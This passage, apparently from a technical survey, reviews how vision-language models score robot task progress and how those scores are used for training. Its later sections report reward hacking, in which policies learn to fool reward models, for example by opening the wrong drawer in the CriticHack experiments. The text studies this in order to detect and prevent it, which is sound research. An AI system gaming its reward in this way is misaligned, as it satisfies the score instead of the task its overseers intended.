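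RRM-Bench-1K includes a harder version of this test, which pairs a video with an instruction that is nearly right but covers only part of the task. For example, if a robot has shelved one of three cups, "shelve the first cup" is complete but "shelve all three cups" isn't, so the narrower instruction should get the higher score.

With the sequence prompt, the general-purpose VLMs scored the narrower instruction higher in 68 to 90% of comparisons. The four Robo-Dopamine models did so in 29 to 38%, VLAC-Cut in 39% and SOLE-R1 in 45%. These specialised models' scores seem to depend more on what the robot did than on how much the instruction required. The 322 comparisons come from only 39 attempts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

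### Judging progress from one picture

Another way to rule out elapsed time is to show the model a single frame of the attempt, so it has no frames to count and no motion to follow. *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in its benchmark, Progress-Bench. The model receives a demonstration of the task and one picture, and estimates how far the task has advanced. The demonstration is either a series of key frames or a list of written steps, with the progress at each step. The benchmark has 3,325 pictures from 240 expert recordings.

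The researchers also trained a small model, ProgressLM-3B, to find the demonstration step that most resembles the picture, then decide whether the picture shows a point before, at or after that step. They trained it on 25,000 written examples, then used reinforcement learning on another 20,000. During reinforcement learning, choosing the right step counted twice as much as giving an accurate score.

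The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and labelled progress within each recording. "Other camera" means the picture and the key frames come from different viewpoints.

| Model | Key frames, same camera | Key frames, other camera | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
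| ProgressLM-3B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

A model can thus estimate progress well from a single picture if it also has a demonstration to compare the picture with. When Ma and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro score single frames without a demonstration, its VOC was close to zero.

When the picture and the key frames come from the same camera, however, a model can do well by matching images that look alike, especially as they also come from the same recording. Using a different camera makes such matching harder, and the Qwen2.5-VL models' scores dropped sharply, evidently because they had relied more on appearance than on task state. The scores of GPT-5 and ProgressLM-3B fell little or not at all, which is better evidence that they recognised the state of the objects.

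Every model in the table did worse with written steps than with key frames from the same camera, because with written steps the model must infer what each action changed. In one task, the robot lifts the lid of a pot, takes out a pumpkin, puts it on a plate and then handles the lid again. The first and last steps look similar, and only the pumpkin's position distinguishes them.

Asking the models, without training, to follow the same two stages helped some and hurt others. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.77 with the other camera but fell from 0.84 to 0.79 with the same camera. Many untrained models also repeatedly gave the same few scores, such as 0%, 50% or 100%.

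For some questions in Progress-Bench, the researchers edited the picture or the demonstration so that the two no longer matched, and the correct answer is "N/A". Most models gave a percentage anyway, while ProgressLM-3B usually answered "N/A". It also wrongly gave that answer to 8.5% of the answerable questions that used key frames.

The results for InternVL3.5-38B show why both kinds of error matter. The model correctly rejected many of the unanswerable questions, but it also rejected 51% of the answerable ones when the picture came from another camera, compared with 0.5% when it came from the same camera. It seems to have treated a change of viewpoint as a different task. These questions don't test whether a model can detect a hidden result, because the mismatch is visible in the input.

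Models can't count frames to estimate progress on Progress-Bench, but its labels still depend on time. Between two key frames, labelled progress rises linearly with time, so an image halfway through a slow grasp is labelled as half a step regardless of what the gripper has achieved. ProgressLM-3B was trained on the same kind of labels, which gives it an advantage over the general-purpose models. The tasks mostly advance without setbacks, so a high score doesn't show that a model would recognise a fallen cup as lost progress.

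## Training robots on progress scores

The harm from errors in a progress score depends on how training uses the score. The table shows four common uses and what each does at frame 4 of the cup video, where an error-free score falls from 0.6 to 0.1.

| Use of the score | What the training does | Effect at frame 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Pays the score itself at every step | Reward of 0.1 |
| Change in score | Pays the difference between consecutive scores | Reward of −0.5 |
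| Weight | Imitates an action more strongly if the score rose after it | The action that dropped the cup counts for less |
| Filter | Keeps or discards whole recordings | The video stays in, because its final score is 1.0 |

Rewards are mainly for robots that learn by practising, while weights and filters apply to existing recordings.

### Why changes in the score cancel out

Let Φ(s_t) be the score at step t of an attempt with T steps. If the robot receives the change in score at each step, its total reward is

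[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

When the rewards are summed, every score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the last score minus the first. In the cup video, the rewards are 0.3, 0.3, −0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. They add up to 1.0, as they would without the fall, so the robot gains nothing by dropping the cup and picking it up again. If the training ignored negative changes, the total would be 1.5, and every further drop and recovery would increase it.

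Errors in the middle of an attempt also cancel out, although they still give misleading feedback about individual movements. An error in the final score remains, so if a cup on the wrong shelf scores 1.0, the robot gets as much reward as it would for using the right one.

### Waiting at 0.9

Rewarding a robot with the score itself at every step can teach it not to finish. Suppose an attempt ends when the robot completes the task or after 100 steps. After 10 steps, the robot is holding the cup just below the shelf, where the score is 0.9. Placing the cup on the next step gives a reward of 1.0 and ends the attempt, while holding it there for the remaining 90 steps gives 90 × 0.9 = 81. If the reward were the change in score instead, the robot would get 0.1 for placing the cup and nothing for waiting.

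Much of the problem comes from ending the attempt on success. If the attempt always ran for 100 steps, a placed cup would earn 90 × 1.0 = 90, more than waiting would. But waiting could still earn more if placing the cup were risky. If the robot dropped it one time in five and scored 0 from then on, trying to place it would earn only 72 on average. A reward for changes in the score has the same flaw, because the expected change from trying is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.1. Adding a bonus of more than 0.125 for real success to that reward would make trying worthwhile.

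Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward at every step also discourages the robot from waiting. With a penalty of 1, a robot that holds the cup at a progress score of 0.9 receives a net reward of -0.1 per step.

For SOLE-R1, Schroeder and colleagues tried rewarding changes in the score but found the score itself sufficient. Their robots received no success signal, so finishing a task probably didn't end the attempt, and the robots would have gained less by waiting to finish. With D&A, Memmel and colleagues use the score itself as the reward when a robot practises, but use changes in the score when it learns from recordings.

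### What the shaping theorem guarantees

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without altering which policies are best. For each step from state s to state s′, the robot receives the task's true reward plus

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping, and Φ is the potential. The same cancellation as before leaves a discounted total of γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is 0 whenever an attempt ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The robot can't change where it starts, so the extra reward shifts the total for every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

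The theorem holds for any potential, even a completely wrong one. A bad potential can slow learning so much that the robot never finds the best policy, but it can't make a worse policy optimal.

This protection depends on the true reward. If there is no true reward and the potential is set to 0 at the end, all policies earn the same total and the robot has nothing to learn. If the final score stays in the total, as in the cup example, it replaces the true reward, and its errors become errors in the reward. A success signal from the same model doesn't restore the protection, because it may be wrong about the same attempts as the progress score.

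### Weighting demonstrated actions

Ordinary imitation treats all recorded actions equally. Ma and colleagues used GVL's scores to give more weight to actions that seemed to advance the task, by minimising the average of

−exp(τ · (v_{k+1} − v_k)) · log π(a_k | o_k).

Here v_k is the score at step k, π(a_k | o_k) is the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action, and τ controls how much the weights differ. The recordings were successful demonstrations on a two-armed robot. Each policy had 10 trials per task.

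| Task | Equal weights | GVL weights | Average VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a banana | 5 | 7 | 0.73 |
| Fold a dress | 7 | 7 | 0.66 |
| Close a laptop | 6.5 | 9 | 0.59 |
| Put a bowl in a rack | 6 | 7 | 0.57 |
| Hand over a pen | 0 | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| Remove gears | 7 | 4.67 | 0.19 |
| Open a drawer | 6 | 4 | 0.09 |

The weights helped on four tasks, made no difference on one and hurt on two. The total over all seven rose only from 37.5 to 40.2 out of 70. The two tasks that got worse had the lowest VOC, because the overhead camera showed too little detail to judge progress. The weights probably favoured actions more or less at random on those tasks. Checking VOC on the demonstrations before using such weights makes sense, but seven tasks are too few to set a threshold.

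Chen and colleagues weighted actions with TOPReward's raw score r, the logarithm of the probability that the task is complete:

weight = min( exp(0.2 · (r_t − r_{t−1})), 2 ).

A rise of 2 gives a weight of 1.49, and a fall of 5 gives 0.37. The weight is never negative, so the policy copies bad actions less but doesn't learn to avoid them. Chen and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations of each of six tasks with a low-cost SO-100 arm. Each score in the table is the sum, over 10 trials, of the share of subtasks completed, so a score of 7 doesn't necessarily mean seven complete successes.

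| Task | Equal weights | TOPReward weights |
|---|---|---|
| Toy car in box | 2 | 3 |
| Red cube on green cube | 1 | 2.33 |
| Pen in cup | 5.67 | 6.33 |
| Doll in box | 7 | 10 |
| Pick up cube | 7 | 10 |
| Cube in cup | 6 | 9 |

All six tasks improved, and the total rose from 28.7 to 40.7 out of 60. Neither experiment compared the weights with a simpler signal, such as how much the arm moved. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from giving less weight to pauses, which doesn't require a good estimate of progress.

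### Filtering recordings

Ma and colleagues also used their VOC-based success detector to discard poor attempts before imitation on the six simulated tasks where they had measured its accuracy. Policies trained on the remaining attempts did better than policies trained on all the attempts at every VOC threshold from 0 to 0.75, with a slight dip at 0.75 because so few recordings were left. When the same VLM filtered the data by answering directly whether each attempt had succeeded, the policies were often worse than those trained on all the attempts.

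A filter can also select parts of recordings. Memmel and colleagues had 50 good and 100 poor demonstrations of taking a particular book from a shelf. They kept the 35% of short action sequences with the largest rise in D&A's score. A policy trained on these sequences took an average of 18.8 seconds in successful attempts, compared with 28.5 seconds for a policy trained on all the demonstrations.

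In the Robometer paper, Liang and colleagues searched unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot for the 100 segments that best matched an instruction. On two tasks, policies trained on Robometer's selection succeeded 4.5 times as often, on average, as those trained on the best alternative method's selection. The other methods also found many relevant segments, but more of these showed failed or clumsy attempts. Even a small amount of bad data harmed the policy.

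### Practising with a score as the reward

Three groups trained real robots with DSRL. This method starts with a pretrained policy that turns random noise into movements, and it learns which noise produces high-reward movements without changing the policy. The table lists each group's own reward model before the alternative.

| Study and task | Success before | Own reward model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
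| Lee et al., toy monkey on towel | 5% | RoboReward 8B: 50% | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5: 10% |
| Lee et al., open drawer | 10% | RoboReward 8B: 80% | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5: 45% |
| Liang et al., one-stage task | 20% | Robometer: 85% | RoboReward 4B: 55% |
| Liang et al., two-stage task | 20% | Robometer: 70% | RoboReward 4B: 20% |
| Memmel et al., fruit in bowl | 10% | D&A: 100% | TOPReward: 5% |

Both Lee and colleagues and Liang and colleagues ran 20 trials for each result, so 85% versus 55% means 17 successes versus 11. Memmel and colleagues' 5% implies at least about 20 trials. Lee and colleagues also had a person reward each success, which raised the success rate to 75% for the monkey and 90% for the drawer. RoboReward came close to human feedback on the drawer but not on the monkey.

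In the fruit task, the robot kept grasping an ice cream cone instead of the banana. D&A gave those attempts no reward, and the robot learned the task in about 90 minutes. TOPReward gave high rewards for both objects, so the robot gained little by switching to the banana. This comparison covers only one task, and D&A again used a stronger VLM than TOPReward did.

RoboReward had a similar fault in Liang and colleagues' tests. It often gave the maximum grade when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake. RoboReward is meant to grade whole attempts, but these tests also used it to supply rewards during them. Lee and colleagues used the larger 8B model and gave a reward only at the end of each attempt.

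Lee and colleagues also tested whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. On three simulated tasks, a model's accuracy on separate recordings correlated at 0.83 with the success of the policy trained with it. They tested only the original VLM and one model at different stages of its training, so the models may have differed more in the number of errors than in the kind. A robot may learn very different things from two models that have the same average error but make different kinds of errors.

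DSRL also starts with a policy that sometimes succeeds. Schroeder and colleagues instead started with robots that moved randomly. In their experiments, Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND led to success rates above 40% on four Meta-World tasks and near zero on almost every other task. A reward that improves a partly trained robot may not help one that has never completed the task.

### High scores without success

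Training on a reward encourages whatever raises the score, which can lead to reward hacking, where a robot learns behaviour that only looks right. When GPT-5 or Gemini provided the reward in Schroeder and colleagues' tests, robots often reached high scores while their true success stayed near zero. For example, the VLMs mistook a gripper near an object for a grasp, or a hidden object for a lifted one. When robots failed with SOLE-R1, the score was more often low too. In those cases, they failed because the reward was too flat or noisy to learn from.

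Schroeder and colleagues also trained a version of SOLE-R1 without recordings of real mistakes, using only expert videos and copies of them with sections reversed. Robots exploited this version much more.

Anyone who measures true success will notice this kind of hacking, because the robot doesn't improve. Hacking is harder to notice when true success also rises.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

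In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Reward models scored the attempts from pictures, while the researchers measured the outcome from the drawer positions recorded by the simulator. They counted a wrong-object failure when the robot opened the upper drawer further and didn't complete the task.

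Each training run started from the same policy and used 5,040 attempts. The reward model stayed fixed throughout. As a control, the researchers ran the same training with the simulator's measure of task completion as the reward. They tested each policy on 512 starting situations, then ran some on a real Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials per reward.

| Reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
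|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Robometer, corrected pictures | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

With Robometer as the reward, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9. Both increases appeared in all five training runs. Using true completion as the reward raised success at least as much but left wrong-object failures almost unchanged, so the increase in those failures came from the Robometer reward rather than the task or the training method. On the real robot, wrong-object failure rates under the two rewards differed by 14 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25.

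Robometer's published training recipe didn't prevent the problem. It combines the progress score with a penalty for each step and ends an attempt when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related drawer experiment, the prediction exceeded that threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

### Why the usual checks passed

On the policy's attempts before training, Robometer was barely better than guessing at separating successes from wrong-object failures, with a ROC-AUC of 0.539. Its ROC-AUC for separating successes from all failures was 0.850, but this figure obscured the problem because most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise.

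Luo and colleagues use a simplified model of training to explain why both outcomes became more common. The policy maximises its reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from its starting behaviour. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each attempt by exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts, even if it scores no higher than success.

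The next table applies this rule to the drawer task with 1/β = 2, assuming every attempt has the average score for its outcome.

| Outcome | Average Robometer score | Share before | Calculated share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17% | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% |

Training replaces low-scoring failures with successes and wrong-drawer attempts, because both score well above the overall average of 0.32. Stronger optimisation favours whichever outcome has the very highest scores. In two runs with another training method, wrong-object failures became dominant and the success rate fell.

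The rule uses only attempts from before training, so it can serve as a warning. Luo and colleagues tested it on a second task, where a robot had to stack a red cube and ignore another cube. The policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so they compared the average score for stacking the wrong cube with the average for stacking the right one. In the one arrangement where the wrong cube scored higher (0.67 against 0.55), training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two, wrong stacks disappeared and success reached 88% and 84%. The rule was right in all nine of their studies, and they had made seven of the predictions before training. But someone has to label the initial attempts by outcome, so the rule can't find a type of failure nobody thought to look for.

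The corrected pictures in the drawer table come from a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and Robometer scores new pictures of the scene. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward. Cancelling the reward whenever another drawer moved didn't work, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

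Luo and colleagues studied only two tasks, both with an object easy to confuse with the right one, so their results show that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

### Why filtering tolerates more errors

A filter can only select from existing attempts. Suppose a dataset contains 450 attempts that put the cup on the correct shelf and 50 that put it on the wrong one, and all 500 score 1.0. The filter keeps them all, so a policy that imitates them will use the wrong shelf about 10% of the time. A robot that practises with the same score can produce new attempts. If the wrong shelf is easier to reach, the share of wrong placements could grow to 100%, because both shelves earn the same score.

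Liang and colleagues note in their survey that selection only requires the score to rank candidates correctly, whereas when the score is used as a reward for practice, the policy optimises against it. This is why RoboReward can filter recordings well despite missing most setbacks. Weighting by score is also fairly tolerant of errors. TOPReward, for example, caps the weight at 2, which limits how much one undeserved rise in the score can count.

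Filtering is riskier when it is very strict or repeated. In another of Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, Robometer tended to score attempts on the wrong drawer above successes, so keeping only the few highest-scoring attempts would have favoured the wrong drawer. If a robot collects new attempts after each round of filtering and retraining, the errors can build up much as they do in direct practice.

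### What a better policy proves

A rise in success shows that the training worked on that task, but the result depends on the initial policy, the learning algorithm and the amount of practice as well as the reward model. Even an inaccurate reward can raise success. If the reward model gives a high score for opening any drawer, a clumsy robot will learn to reach for a handle and pull, which also makes it better at opening the right drawer. Testing in a room with only one drawer would not reveal the error.

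Testing for this requires measuring the outcome independently of the reward model and counting failures by type. It also helps to train a second policy on the true outcome for comparison. Without that comparison, the extra wrong-drawer attempts in *CriticHack* could have looked like a side effect of practice.
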